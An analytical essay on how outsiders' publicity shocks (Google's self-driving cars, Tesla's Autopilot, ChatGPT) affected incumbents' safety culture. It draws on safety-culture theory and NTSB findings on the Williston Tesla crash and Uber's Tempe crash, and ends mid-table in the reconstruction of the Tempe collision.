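# Outsider publicity shocks and incumbents' safety culture: self-driving cars, electric cars and AI chatbots

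## Publicity shocks, safety culture and the evidence for a change

Grant and Metz reported in the New York Times that Google's management declared a "code red" in December 2022, a few weeks after the AI lab OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT, and reassigned teams, including some from its Trust and Safety department, to develop and release new AI products. What happens to the reviews, staff and habits that keep established firms' products safe when those firms hurry to respond to an outsider's public demonstration?

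The car industry had already faced the question twice, after Google revealed its self-driving cars in October 2010 and again as Tesla's electric cars won buyers. A few terms fit all three cases. A publicity shock is a public event that suddenly makes a rival's capability visible to customers, investors and managers, whether or not experts already knew about the technology. An outsider entrant is a firm with no established position in the industry it enters, and an incumbent is a firm with an established business that the entrant threatens. The same company can be an outsider in one industry and an incumbent in another, as Google was in cars and search. An incumbent often responds through a response unit, which is a team, division or acquired company whose job is to catch up. Examples include Uber's Advanced Technologies Group, General Motors' Cruise and Google's team for the chatbot Bard.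 A response unit may have its own safety arrangements, so it can be less careful than its parent company.

In December 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "code red" too, this time over Google's Gemini 3 model. He delayed other projects, including advertising, to put more resources into ChatGPT, according to *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges* (Goldman, 2025). This case does not fit the definition, because Google was by then an established competitor in chatbots. It is still a useful comparison, because if safety work suffers just as much when the rival is familiar, the harm probably does not come from the rival being an outsider.

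### Publicity and technical surprise

ChatGPT can't have been much of a technical surprise to Google. Google's researchers had developed the technology at its core, and the company had a chatbot, LaMDA, that Grant and Metz judged could rival ChatGPT. Goldman reported that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in 2025 that without ChatGPT the company would probably have launched its own chatbot "maybe a few months down the line". Pichai added that Google's chatbot still had a lot of issues in 2022.

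Carmakers had a warning of their own. In November 2007 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, sent eleven robot vehicles through a mock city with other traffic, and by DARPA's account six of them finished. The winner was an SUV named Boss, built by Carnegie Mellon University and General Motors, according to NREC's *Urban Challenge*, a page from the university's robotics engineering centre. Boss averaged about 14 miles an hour over some 55 miles. Carnegie Mellon University's *First-Place Finish* lists the parts maker Continental and Google among the sponsors. The team's leader, William Whittaker, said that "once the perception of what's possible changes it never goes back". That may have been true of roboticists, but car buyers, shareholders and boards mostly do not follow robot races, and Google's announcement changed their view three years later.

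The difference matters for safety because a firm surprised by new technology has to do more research, while a firm that already has the technology but hasn't released it faces pressure over the decision to release, which is when safety reviews take place. This distinction is clearer for Google in 2022 than for the carmakers. Boss had driven slowly round one closed course, and General Motors had nothing like it ready to sell, so the carmakers faced a real engineering gap as well as the publicity.

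### Four accounts of safety culture

The phrase "safety culture" comes from the nuclear industry. An advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) introduced it in 1986, in its review of the Chernobyl accident. The phrase spread before it had a clear definition, so the group proposed one in the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991), which engineers usually call INSAG-4. Under that definition, a safety culture consists of the characteristics and attitudes, in organisations and individuals, that make safety an overriding priority, so that safety issues get "the attention warranted by their significance".

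The IAEA group admitted that attitudes are intangible, so it proposed to judge them by their tangible results. Because it expected everyone in the industry to reply "But this is what we do already", it added pages of pointed questions. It asked what standing the senior safety manager has compared with the heads of other functions, whether staff follow the procedure even when a quicker method is available, and whether managers use a delay in starting up a plant, when a safety problem causes one, to show that safety comes first. The group also wanted an independent internal unit to monitor safety and report to senior management, and enough experienced staff to work "without undue haste or pressure". In a car or software company, the equivalent would be postponing a launch when reviewers find a fault and including the head of safety in the meeting where executives set the launch date.

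James Reason, a psychologist at the University of Manchester, was more interested in what people know and whether they pass it on. *Achieving a safe culture* (Reason, 1998) describes a safe culture as an informed one, in which the people who run a system have up-to-date knowledge of what could go wrong with it. That depends on a reporting culture, in which staff report their errors and near misses. They will do so only in a just culture, where everyone understands which behaviour is acceptable and which is not. To study this in a firm, a researcher would track what happens to near-miss reports and the engineers who file them.

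Reason did not expect even an excellent organisation to find all of its weaknesses. He thought the cultural difference lay in how organisations respond to the ones they know about. His example is the British bank Barings. Shortly before it collapsed, managers in London noticed that they could not account for tens of millions of pounds in their Singapore office's dealings. The treasurer later admitted that balancing the books should have come first, but "there was always something else more pressing". A publicity shock can similarly give managers urgent work that delays their response to known weaknesses.

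The sociologist Diane Vaughan used the term normalization of deviance to describe how people come to see a known fault as normal. She studied the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in January 1986 after rubber seals called O-rings failed in cold weather. Engineers had seen damage to the seals on earlier flights, but each time the departure from predicted performance "was redefined as an acceptable risk", as University of Chicago Press' *The Normalization of Deviance* quotes her. Vaughan recalled in Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* that she had gone to the archives expecting "amoral, calculating managers" but found that NASA had consistently followed its own decision procedure.

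In *System Effects*, Vaughan says that two further conditions kept the process going. One was a "culture of production", in which schedules and budgets influenced engineering decisions. The other was "structural secrecy", in which the organisation's layers kept the people responsible for oversight from seeing how serious the problem was. A company would show the same pattern if it skipped a test once to meet a deadline, saw no harm follow, and then treated the reduced testing as normal.

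Normalization is slower than a publicity shock. If a firm drops a test in the week after a rival's launch, its managers have presumably made a conscious choice. Skipping the test becomes normal only later, if nothing goes wrong. Normalization also happened at NASA, under pressure from its budget and its own launch schedule rather than from an outsider. Anyone who blames an outsider for a change in an incumbent's culture therefore has to allow for drift that might have happened anyway.

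The last account of safety culture comes from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents. Its report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) adapts a British nuclear committee's wording from 1993. It defines safety culture as the individual and group values, perceptions, attitudes and skills that reflect how an organisation approaches the management of safety. Under this definition every organisation has a safety culture, good or bad, whereas the IAEA group described something admirable that an organisation might lack. The NTSB's definition is therefore better for comparing a firm with its earlier self. The comparison needs to establish how much weight the firm gives safety when it conflicts with other aims, and whether that weight has changed.

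The NTSB also used a four-part scheme from aviation, the safety management system, and found all four parts deficient in Uber's self-driving unit:

- *Safety policy* sets out methods, processes and the structure of the organisation.
- *Risk management* determines whether a hazard calls for a new control or a change to an old one.
- *Safety assurance* checks that the controls work and looks for new risks.
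- *Safety promotion* covers training and communication.

Despite this theory, there is little hard evidence that a better safety culture by itself lowers accident rates. Observers can use the concept to decide what to examine, but they would be mistaken to treat it as a measured cause.

### Processes, staffing and norms

Outsiders cannot directly observe how much weight a firm gives to safety, but they can often find signs of it in the firm's safety processes, safety staffing and norms.

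A safety process is a formal step that can delay, change or stop a release, such as a risk review, a test requirement or a sign-off. Having one on paper proves little. NASA held a formal, open and adversarial review before every shuttle launch, but as Vaughan describes it, the reviewers approved the flights with damaged seals because they depended on the project engineers' own analysis. The best sign that a process is strong is that it has delayed a launch. Signs that it is weakening include releases that go ahead over a reviewer's objection and reviews that get shorter while the product gets more complicated.

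Safety staffing means the number, share, seniority and authority of the people whose job is to find and reduce hazards. The presidential commission on Challenger found that NASA had cut its safety workforce even as it flew more often, which is a clear sign of a weakening safety culture. A company may show similar signs by moving safety staff to product work, or by having the head of safety report to the person in charge of the launch instead of the chief executive.

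Changes in norms are harder to detect. Norms are what staff expect to happen when they raise a concern, and which risks they treat as acceptable. A known fault that stays open through several releases is a fair sign that staff have come to accept it. A fall in the number of concerns staff file is more ambiguous, because it could mean fewer hazards or more fear of reporting them. If nothing else about the product has improved, Reason's account of reporting gives grounds to suspect fear.

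The three need not change together. Reason separated what an organisation *has* (structures, controls, policies) from what it *is* (the beliefs and values of its members). He thought managers could change the structures much more easily, though he allowed that new practices may eventually change beliefs too. Processes and staffing are things a firm has, so it could add a review board while its engineers are learning that objections are unwelcome.

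### What each kind of evidence can show

Accident investigators obtain documents and interviews that outsiders would otherwise never see. In ASA Culture Section (2018), Vaughan explains that she built her Challenger study on archives, transcripts from the official investigation and her own interviews. But such files exist only where there was an accident. A firm that took the same shortcuts but was lucky enough to avoid an accident leaves none, and neither does a firm whose staff prevented one. Reason borrowed the organisational theorist Karl Weick's description of safety as a "dynamic non-event", meaning that it takes constant work and produces nothing to observe. Accident reports can therefore explain how an unsafe unit worked, but not how common such units are or whether hurried firms have more of them.

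Investigators' findings also depend on what they look for. The commission on Challenger gave a chapter to schedule pressure but did not name NASA's culture as a cause. The board that investigated the loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003 did, and Vaughan worked on its staff. Vaughan argues that the organisational causes of the two accidents, 17 years apart, were strikingly similar. An older report with no finding about culture is therefore only weak evidence that the culture was sound.

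Recalls, a manufacturer's formal campaigns to repair safety defects in vehicles already on the road, leave a wider record than deaths do, because a defect can lead to a recall before anyone dies. But the count also rises when a carmaker sells more cars, its engineers look harder for defects, or a regulator presses it to act, so a high count can reflect either carelessness or candour.

Reporters hear mostly from insiders who have quit, lost their jobs or become angry enough to leak, and seldom from contented ones. Discounting the critics and trusting those who stayed would not correct for this, because Vaughan's work shows that at NASA the people who saw no problem were the ones who had normalised it. Documents help, and Grant and Metz had a memo and an audio recording behind their account of how Pichai upended the work of many groups at Google. That account is better supported than the phrase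 "code red", which Pichai later said he had not used himself, though Fortune (2023) noted that he did not deny somebody had. Outsiders can still misread documents. Vaughan told Columbia Magazine that the Challenger commission had not understood the language NASA's managers were using, and so had not understood how they reached their decision.

Staffing figures are less reliable than they look. If a company grows from 400 employees to 1,200 and its safety staff from 20 to 30, it has ten more safety staff, but their share of the workforce has halved from 5% to 2.5%. Safety staff can also lose authority without any change in their numbers. After Challenger, NASA set up the new headquarters safety office that the commission had asked for, which would have counted as an improvement in a headcount. But, as Vaughan recounts, the office lacked the direct authority the commission had specified. The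 safety offices at NASA's centres still got their money from the activities they oversaw.

Reason gives an older example of a safeguard kept for show. In the Victorian navy, a gleaming ship was the main way to win promotion, so crews took watertight doors off their hinges and polished them until they were no longer watertight. Published safety policies and impressive job titles can likewise be kept up for appearance at the expense of safety.

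A before-and-after comparison also needs a baseline, and it is easy to overrate how careful a firm was before the shock. Google had safety reasons to hold back its chatbot, LaMDA, since such systems mixed fiction with fact and could produce hate speech. It also had a commercial reason, because chatbots were poorly suited to digital advertising, which Grant and Metz put at more than 80% of the company's revenue the year before. To the extent that the advertising business kept LaMDA off the market, a faster release after ChatGPT is a change of business strategy and only partly a loss of caution. Pichai's estimate of a few months' difference is almost the only direct statement of what Google would have done without ChatGPT, but he is an interested party and gave it nearly three years later.

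Safety practices can also decline over time without a new rival, which further complicates the baseline. Several of NASA's safety reforms after Challenger were undone over the following years, partly by decisions of the White House and Congress. Formal models of technology races give reasons to expect that rivalry makes firms less careful, but showing that it did requires evidence from actual firms. The most convincing evidence would track one process in one firm from well before the shock, date the change to the week or month, and compare it with the same process in a similar firm that the shock did not reach.

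## Google's self-driving cars and the carmakers' first response, 2010–2017

On Saturday 9 October 2010 Google announced that it had been running self-driving cars on California's public roads. Sebastian Thrun, the roboticist who led the project, described it on the company's blog, and John Markoff, who had ridden in one of the cars, reported on it in the New York Times. The cars had covered 140,000 miles. Thrun wrote that a backup driver always sat behind the wheel to monitor the software, according to the Associated Press's *Google tests cars that can steer without drivers* (2010). The fleet consisted of six Toyota Priuses and one Audi, according to Scientific American's *Hands-Off Training*.

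The Times reported that the cars had driven those miles with "occasional human control", a phrase that VentureBeat and others repeated. The phrase doesn't specify how often a human took over or what would have happened otherwise. VentureBeat also repeated the Times's figure of 1,000 miles without intervention for seven cars. Even if each car drove 1,000 miles, the total without intervention would be 7,000 miles, or 5% of all the miles driven.

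Some of the interventions were probably unnecessary. During Markoff's ride, a cyclist ran a red light and the human took the wheel just in case. Brad Templeton, who blogged about robot cars, wrote in Brad Ideas' *Google robocar breakthrough* that the sensor records later showed the car had detected the bicycle and would have been expected to avoid it. A count of takeovers therefore overstates the number of crashes the humans prevented, though only Google could work out by how much.

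Templeton was impressed, and said that Google had got there sooner than he had predicted. Some of his readers were unimpressed. One asked how many times the cars would have crashed if the humans had trusted the computer, and called that "the only question that matters". Another thought the human supervision made the demonstration rigged. Templeton rejected "rigged" because Google had been open about the supervisors, but he agreed that the first reader had asked the big question. He guessed that the target should be a billion miles between deaths and 10 million between accidents. Google's cars had driven 140,000 miles, about one-seventieth of the target distance between accidents, so even a perfect unsupervised record over that distance could not have shown that they were good enough.

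Google's cars could drive themselves only on routes that staff had already driven by hand, recording them with the car's sensors and marking the stoplights and school zones. Chris Urmson, the project's technical lead, told Scientific American in 2011 that the car would probably be confused if a highway department shifted the lanes by half a width. John Leonard, who had led the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's team in the 2007 robot race, admired the work but thought it very different from turning a robot loose with little prior information. He recalled a car that had crossed the United States in the 1990s and driven itself 98.2% of the way. The remaining 1.8% is about 50 miles of a roughly 2,800-mile journey. Leonard argued that those miles contain the unexpected events, which are the hardest part. Urmson largely agreed and said Google hadn't really addressed that problem yet.

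So the experts knew what was missing. Leonard told Markoff, in a comment MIT News reprinted, that he worried about "public misunderstanding of what has been accomplished".

### Mockery and small steps

The carmakers showed no urgency. In the week of the announcement Levin (2010), in *When can consumers buy a Google driverless car?*, asked BMW and Toyota for a response, and neither offered a date. A BMW spokesman said every new technology took three to five years of gestation before BMW could introduce it. Toyota's spokesman said the company had been working on autonomous vehicles and would be "a leader" when they arrived.

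Chrysler made a joke of it. In February 2011 its Dodge brand launched a campaign for the Charger, a muscle car, at the Chicago Auto Show, as Autoblog's *AdSpotting* (2011) recorded. One advertisement listed hands-free driving, cars that park themselves and "an unmanned car driven by a search-engine company", and then warned viewers how that film ends: "with robots harvesting our bodies for energy". The wording is in Business Insider's *Here's the biggest thing Google got wrong about self-driving cars*. An advertisement is weak evidence of what a company's engineers are doing. But it does suggest that Chrysler's marketers saw no customers slipping away to Google. Ford's leaders were no more alarmed. As late as 2012 they regarded self-driving cars as a frivolous Silicon Valley project, according to Griffith (2016), in *Who Will Build the Next Great Car Company?*

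The engineers were working on driver assistance, in which the car steers and brakes but the human remains responsible. GM demonstrated one such system, Super Cruise, in 2013. The industry expected to add these features one at a time, and it had a safety argument for doing so. Ken Koibuchi, who ran intelligent-vehicle development at Toyota, said that drivers must not think they could nap at the wheel and that "overconfidence must be avoided". He also said that driving was "essentially very fun", a view in which Toyota had an obvious interest because it sells cars to drivers. Both remarks are in the Daily Herald's *Google's driverless future at odds with automakers*, from September 2014.

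By then Google had made a second public announcement. On 27 May 2014 it announced at least 100 test cars of its own design, with two seats, a top speed of 25 miles an hour and no steering wheel. It later agreed to fit a wheel and pedals because California required them. Mark Reuss, GM's head of product development, told reporters that Google could become "a very serious competitive threat" if it set its mind to it. He also said that GM was not in a race with Google and that the change would be "a creep", according to the Daily Herald's *GM Executive*. Others in the industry laughed at the new car. In Audi's letter to shareholders, Griffith found a German professor calling it an "ugly potato".

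Despite the jokes, some carmakers had begun to act. Toyota had set up an intelligent-vehicle group in January 2014 to bring automated features to market as quickly as possible. Egil Juliussen, an analyst at IHS Automotive, told the Daily Herald that Google had "shamed" carmakers into spending more and that research budgets at all the major companies had jumped. He gave no figures, and the carmakers had not disclosed what they were spending on self-driving features. Levin (2014), in *GM takes a public step into driverless car tech*, thought that Google had spurred carmakers both to accelerate their work and to publicise it. Outsiders can see publicity much more easily than they can see whether the work has sped up.

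### When the money moved

The large commitments with clear dates came in 2015 and 2016. Ford's research chief told Griffith that the company's executives realised, while preparing a speech for a trade show in early 2015, that they had to change course. In January 2015 GM's technology chief said he was open to working with Google (Geier, 2015, *GM open to working with Google on developing self-driving cars*). In October Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said the company needed carmakers as partners, and Urmson hinted that a car could be on sale within four years. Levin (2015), in *Google's self-driving cars are coming sooner than you think*, wrote that Google's progress had "lit a fire" under the industry.

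Carmakers then began making deals with ride-hailing and self-driving companies. In November 2015 GM's president, Dan Ammann, heard a co-founder of the ride-hailing company Lyft tell the Los Angeles Auto Show that car ownership was ending. Ammann took him to a hotel suite, where they worked out a $500 million investment in Lyft in three hours. In March 2016 GM spent $1 billion on Cruise, a self-driving start-up with 40 staff, and Ford created a subsidiary for transport services. In May Toyota formed a partnership with Uber, and Volkswagen put $300 million into the ride-hailing company Gett. Also that month, Fiat Chrysler agreed to let Google fit 100 of its minivans with self-driving equipment, which Chrysler had mocked five years earlier to sell Chargers.

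GM bought Cruise more than five years after Google first revealed its self-driving cars. The 2010 announcement may have started the process, but it can't alone explain the timing. By the time of the purchase, sensors had become cheap and machine learning had improved. Tesla was selling cars that steered themselves on highways, and Uber was worth more than GM. Ammann said he was following customers who wanted to use cars without owning them.

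Engineers were already hard to hire before the deals. Koibuchi complained in 2014 that Toyota needed specialists in computer vision and artificial intelligence and that Google's speed made them hard to find. Google had meanwhile recruited from Toyota, BMW and Mercedes-Benz. Both companies wanted these people to build the systems. The published numbers from this period count engineers and dollars but not safety staff, so the best evidence on safety comes from the products.

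### Super Cruise and the driver's eyes

In September 2014 GM's chief executive, Mary Barra, promised a car in two years that would allow hands-free driving in some conditions (Smith, 2014, *GM to offer automated driving technology in 2016, Barra says*). The car was to be the Cadillac CT6. In January 2016 GM delayed the launch to 2017, saying that it needed to get the system right and keep owners safe, and Autoblog (2016) quoted Reuss as saying, "It will come out when it is ready."

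GM's claim that it delayed the system for safety needs supporting evidence, because a company running late has an incentive to describe the delay that way. GM later told WardsAuto that it had re-examined highway intersections, bridges and tunnels, "all the difficult situations", and that the delay had put it behind competitors such as Mercedes-Benz that already had a similar system on the road. If that account is right, GM's safety process was strong enough to delay a launch.

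The source of GM's caution is less clear. The company had spent much of 2014 under criminal and regulatory investigation over defective ignition switches, and another scandal would have been very damaging. It could also learn from Tesla's problems. Gardner Business Media pointed out that the January delay came only days after Tesla said it was adjusting its own system because several owners had reported erratic driving and near-crashes. In July 2016, after the news of a death in a Tesla, Barra said that GM would "step back" and re-evaluate the technology, according to The Drive's *Drive Wire for July 25, 2016* (2016). For a while she declined to name a date, though a Cadillac spokesman still expected 2017.

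Super Cruise finally appeared on the 2018-model CT6. The better a driver-assistance system drives, the less the human watches, yet the human still has to notice what the system misses. GM therefore put a small camera on top of the steering column, pointed only at the driver. It tracked the position of the driver's head using infrared light, which works in the dark without dazzling anyone. If the driver seemed not to be paying attention, the car issued a series of alerts. If the driver still did not take over, the plan described by Fortune (2016) was for the car to slow down and turn on its hazard lights. Head position indicates roughly where a driver is looking, but not whether the driver is thinking about the road.

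GM also limited where the system worked. GM TechLink's *Common Questions on Super Cruise Operation* describes it as a feature for limited-access freeways, where no traffic crosses, and warns that it cannot steer around anything in the road. In March 2016 GM asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car-safety regulator, whether the stopped car could lawfully switch on its own hazard lights. NHTSA said it could, but raised concerns about the system's safety.

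### Autopilot and the Williston crash

Tesla had talked with Google about self-driving technology before building its own system. In October 2015, Tesla released Autopilot as a software update to cars that customers already owned. It labelled the software a beta, meaning unfinished, and told owners to stay vigilant. *Cadillac delays CT6 Super Cruise to avoid Tesla controversy* (Davies, 2016) contrasted this choice with GM's refusal to release anything until it was confident.

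Autopilot had no camera watching the driver. It measured torque, the turning force on the steering wheel, and the weight of a resting hand was enough to register. When it detected none, it went through a sequence that the NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017) sets out:

1. A message on the instrument panel reads "Hold Steering Wheel".
2. If the driver does nothing, a chime sounds.
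3. A second, louder chime follows.
4. A final message tells the driver to put hands on the wheel to keep the set speed.
5. The car slows to a stop in its lane and turns on its hazard lights.

The driver could reset the sequence any number of times by touching the wheel. Above 45 miles an hour, the first message appeared after the driver's hands had been off the wheel for one to five minutes, depending on conditions. At lower speeds, it appeared only if the car was cornering hard enough.

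On 7 May 2016, near Williston, Florida, a truck turned left across a divided highway in front of a Tesla Model S travelling at 74 miles an hour on Autopilot. The car went under the trailer, which sheared off its roof, and the driver died. Neither he nor the car had braked. The two drivers could have had up to 10.4 seconds to see each other.

The car's records show how little Autopilot required of him. It was active for 37 minutes of the 41-minute trip and detected his hands on the wheel for 25 seconds of that time, about 1%. The longest period between alerts without his hands detected on the wheel was nearly six minutes. The first message appeared seven times and the first chime sounded six times, but the second chime never sounded, so he must have touched the wheel after every warning and thereby met the software's requirements.

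The NTSB attributed the crash to the truck driver's failure to yield and the car driver's inattention, which it traced to overreliance on the automation. It added that Autopilot's design had contributed because it "permitted his prolonged disengagement from the driving task". The NTSB considered steering-wheel torque a poor measure of attention, since driving is a visual task and a driver can touch the wheel without looking up. Tesla also instructed drivers in its manual to use automatic steering only on highways and limited-access roads, but the software did not enforce this rule, even though Autopilot's sensors and maps could identify the type of road. The highway at Williston had cross traffic, which Autopilot was not designed to detect. Under GM's restriction, Super Cruise would not have been available there.

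Still, established carmakers' systems shared some of the limitations of Tesla's. Infiniti, Mercedes-Benz, BMW, Audi and Volvo all sold cars that used steering-wheel torque to judge attention, and the NTSB recommended that their makers, as well as Tesla, develop something better. NHTSA investigated separately and found no defect in the design of Tesla's crash-avoidance systems. Through the 2016 model year, none of the companies it contacted had emergency brakes designed for crossing traffic.

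In September 2016, Tesla tightened its limits on using Autopilot with hands off the wheel. Above 45 miles an hour on the roads Tesla preferred for Autopilot, the first warning now came after three minutes if the car was following another, and after two minutes otherwise. A driver who received three warnings lost automatic steering for an hour or until they restarted the car. At 8 to 45 miles an hour, the first warning still came after ten minutes. The United Nations' rule for lane-keeping systems, due to take effect in 2018, called for a warning after 15 seconds. Drivers could also still use Autopilot on any road with adequate lane markings.

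### Dissent among Tesla's engineers

Some of the people who built Autopilot had objected before it went on sale. Evan Nakano, an engineer who had worked on safety features, resigned weeks before the release. In his resignation letter, which other employees received and the Wall Street Journal later saw, he blamed "reckless decision making that has potentially put customer lives at risk", as quoted in BGR's *Even Tesla engineers don't think Autopilot is as good as Musk claims* (2017). More than a dozen people who had worked on the project told the Journal about clashes over deadlines, design and marketing. The paper counted at least ten engineers and four top managers who had left in recent months. Several employees recalled that when someone asked how Tesla could brand the next version "Full Self-Driving", Autopilot's director, who resigned two months later, replied that it was "Elon's decision".

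Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, declined to comment on the report, saying the paper was extremely unlikely to treat Tesla fairly, but Tesla said that the team had grown by 35, to more than 100 people. Electrek's *WSJ casts negative light on Tesla's Autopilot ambitions* took the company's side, pointing out that most of the sources were anonymous, that Nakano had worked on Autopilot for only eight months, and that malfunctions in test versions are no surprise.

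Electrek is right about test versions, but Nakano was complaining about how managers made decisions, and a few more months in the job might not have changed that. His letter also has an advantage over most testimony from former staff, because he wrote it before anyone had died. The team's growth doesn't show whether the people who left were the ones who had raised concerns. CNN's reporting suggests that Musk had heard at least some of those concerns and weighed them differently. Slashdot's *Elon Musk Rolled Out Autopilot Despite Engineers' Safety Concerns, Says Report* quotes a report that he "brushed aside certain concerns as negligible compared to Autopilot's overall lifesaving potential". If he was right about the lives saved, waiting would also have led to deaths. But nobody could check this without reliable data on how many miles people drove with such systems, which the NTSB was still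 asking for in 2017.

### Room to choose

Google had encountered the problem of inattentive drivers first. In 2012 its employees tested partial autonomy similar to what became Autopilot. When the company saw that drivers' attention drifted, it gave up the idea and pursued full autonomy instead, according to Bloomberg's reporting in Business Insider. GM and Tesla were working on the same technology in the same few years. GM responded to the problem by adding a camera and delaying its launch, while Tesla released its system with a torque sensor and a warning in the manual.

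Google's publicity can't explain that difference, since GM and Tesla had both seen it. Tesla was an outsider in the car industry with a young brand built on new technology, while GM had an established business to protect and was under investigation. Comparing only two firms can't show which of these factors mattered most, or whether the difference was due to Musk and Barra themselves.

GM probably benefited from having years to respond. Autopilot came out five years after Google first revealed its self-driving cars, and Super Cruise came out after seven. Nobody could buy a Google car during that time. By waiting another year, GM lost some prestige and perhaps some Cadillac buyers, but not a large share of its sales. Reuss's answer would have been much harder to give at a company that was losing customers to the rival's product every week.

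In December 2016 Google turned its self-driving car project into a separate company, Waymo. Waymo's chief executive, John Krafcik, said that its cars would keep their steering wheels after all, and blamed regulation. Business Insider thought it more likely that Google had given in to pressure to get something to market, noting that Uber already had a self-driving pilot running in Pittsburgh.

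## Uber's self-driving unit and the death in Tempe, 2015–2020

Uber had more to fear from Google's cars than the carmakers did, because it sold rides, and a rival that didn't have to share fares with human drivers could charge far less. In *Travis Kalanick on Uber's bet on self-driving cars*, from August 2016, Carson asked Kalanick, Uber's chief executive, why he called the technology existential. Kalanick replied that Uber had to be at least tied for first, because otherwise the leader would launch a cheaper or better ride service, and "then Uber is no longer a thing". He admitted that Uber was still catching up and that nobody had yet invented some of what it needed.

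This was a forecast, since no driverless service was taking Uber's customers in 2016, but Kalanick was already spending money because of it. That week Uber announced a $300 million deal with Volvo and the purchase of Otto, a self-driving truck start-up. Fortune (2016) attributed his aggression to a belief that he was playing a zero-sum game. Kalanick thought Uber had to be first, whereas GM could delay Super Cruise for a year and lose little.

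Uber began by hiring people who already knew how to build self-driving cars. In February 2015 Carnegie Mellon University (2015) announced a partnership with Uber on mapping, vehicle safety and autonomy, based partly at the university's robotics engineering centre. Uber then hired 40 people from the centre, six principal investigators and 34 engineers, out of a staff of just over 100 engineers and scientists (Fortune, 2015). A year after the announcement, the partners had not worked on a single project together, according to Reuters' *One Year After Announcing Pact, the Uber-Carnegie Mellon Partnership Is Stalled* (2016).

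The new unit, later called the Advanced Technologies Group (ATG), started from almost nothing. An early employee told the Tribune-Review that he arrived to find five Ford Fusions in pieces on the shop floor. ATG therefore had no older safety culture that the race with Google could damage. For most of its history, it is more useful to compare ATG with what a careful company would have built rather than with its own past, though ATG did later remove a few of its safeguards.

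In December 2016 Uber put its cars on San Francisco's streets without the permit California required, and the state revoked their registrations. Arizona's governor, Doug Ducey, tweeted an invitation within hours, and the next day Uber loaded the cars onto trucks bound for his state, as Wired's *‘I’m the Operator’* (2022) recounts. Arizona did not ask companies to apply before testing. By March 2018 ATG employed over 1,000 people in five locations. Its centre in Tempe, near Phoenix, had 40 cars and 254 vehicle operators, the employees who sat in the test cars and were meant to take over when the software failed. They had 16 supervisors, one for every 16 operators.

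### Miles and interventions

ATG's managers measured progress largely in miles. According to documents described by Fortune (2017), the fleet drove itself 5,000 miles a week in early February 2017 and just over 20,000 in early March. International Business Times' *Leaked documents reveal how often self-driving Ubers need human intervention* dates the lower figure to the start of the year, but either way the weekly mileage quadrupled within a couple of months. By late 2017 Uber boasted of 84,000 miles a week. Employees told Wired that leaders had demanded they "crush miles". Jonathan Barentine, who trained the operators, called the targets "pretty purposely outrageous goals".

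Uber's cars were much less capable than their mileage suggested. Waymo reported that its cars in California had averaged nearly 5,600 miles before a driver had to take control. In March 2018 Uber was struggling to reach its target of 13 miles per intervention in Arizona, according to internal documents cited in *Uber’s self-driving cars were struggling before Arizona crash* (Wakabayashi, 2018). The ratio of about 430 to one is rough because companies test on different roads and count interventions differently, but no plausible difference in counting would close a gap that large.

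Counting miles between interventions can also make testing more dangerous, because an operator who knows managers want a high number has a reason not to take over. Uber later conceded in its safety report that some of its measures of progress had created "perverse incentives", Business Insider reported in 2018. Some staff also received bonuses for reaching milestones quickly. Uber said that only a few people had been eligible and that it had since ended the bonuses.

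### A safety job without a safety manager

ATG had no senior safety manager, the post whose standing the IAEA group asked about. The NTSB found that it also had no safety division, no formal safety plan and no manager whose sole job was to assess the risk of testing on public roads. The head of operations, who had no experience of safety management, assessed that risk and was responsible both for running the tests and for deciding whether the cars were safe to send out.

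ATG had rules for its operators but enforced them unevenly. Its policy called for drug tests before hiring, at random and after a crash, but the operator in the Tempe crash never took one, even after the crash. The NTSB ruled out impairment as a factor. The company had no programme for managing fatigue beyond a memo reminding supervisors that tired operators could go home.

ATG treated phone use similarly. Every car had a camera pointed at the operator, and ATG said that managers spot-checked the recordings. It could not document how often, and it told the NTSB that the checks were infrequent and usually followed a report of a possible violation. One supervisor told Wired, "We didn't want the operators thinking that we were just spying on them". Barentine remembered that regular checks and ride-alongs dwindled as the mileage rose, which is some of the better evidence that safeguards at ATG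 declined over time.

ATG made few checks, but between April 2017 and February 2018 it still caught 18 operators using their phones, and the true number was probably higher. ATG's policy made phone use while operating a vehicle a firing offence, but it fired nine of the 18 and retrained the rest. One of those it fired, Flavio Beltran, had designed the office poster warning operators not to use their phones. A colleague in a passing car saw him photographing a plane's contrail.

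### From two operators to one

Until the autumn of 2017, each test car carried two people. One sat in the driver's seat, watching the road and ready to take over, while the other used a laptop to follow the car's path and record anything unusual. In September and October, ATG gave both jobs to one person, who recorded events on a tablet mounted on the dashboard.

ATG told the NTSB that moving from two operators per car to one was an operational decision that let it run more test cars, and that the tablet had made the recording easy enough for one person. Tempe's 254 operators could have staffed 127 cars at once in pairs, or 254 working alone, so the number of cars and shifts became the limit on testing. Some employees heard that Uber wanted to spread its labour costs over more miles, but Uber denied to Wired that cost was a factor.

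The NTSB accepted that the tablet simplified the work, but a lone operator still had more to do than before and had to look away from the road for some of it. A software engineer told Business Insider that it was "like watching their cellphone 10 to 15% of the time". According to Barentine, companies typically sent an operator out alone only when the software was more mature and needed fewer takeovers. His colleagues in training were "very uneasy".

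A second person also makes it awkward to break the rules. Adam Caplinger, an operator in Pittsburgh, took a photo with his phone on his first day alone and reported himself. The video showed that he had kept typing while the car was moving, which he hadn't remembered. He and Beltran both told Wired that they would never have taken their pictures with a colleague in the car. Fired employees have a motive to blame the company, but the NTSB similarly saw a second operator as an extra pair of eyes and a reminder of the first one's duties.

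### The last six seconds

At 9:58 on the evening of 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg, who was 49, was pushing a bicycle across Mill Avenue in Tempe, away from any crosswalk. One of ATG's Volvos was approaching at about 44 miles an hour on its own software. Its sensors included radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The NTSB reconstructed what the software made of their data:

| Seconds before impact | Classification of Herzberg | Predicted path, and the car's response |
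|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between standing still and travelling along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Travelling along the next lane |
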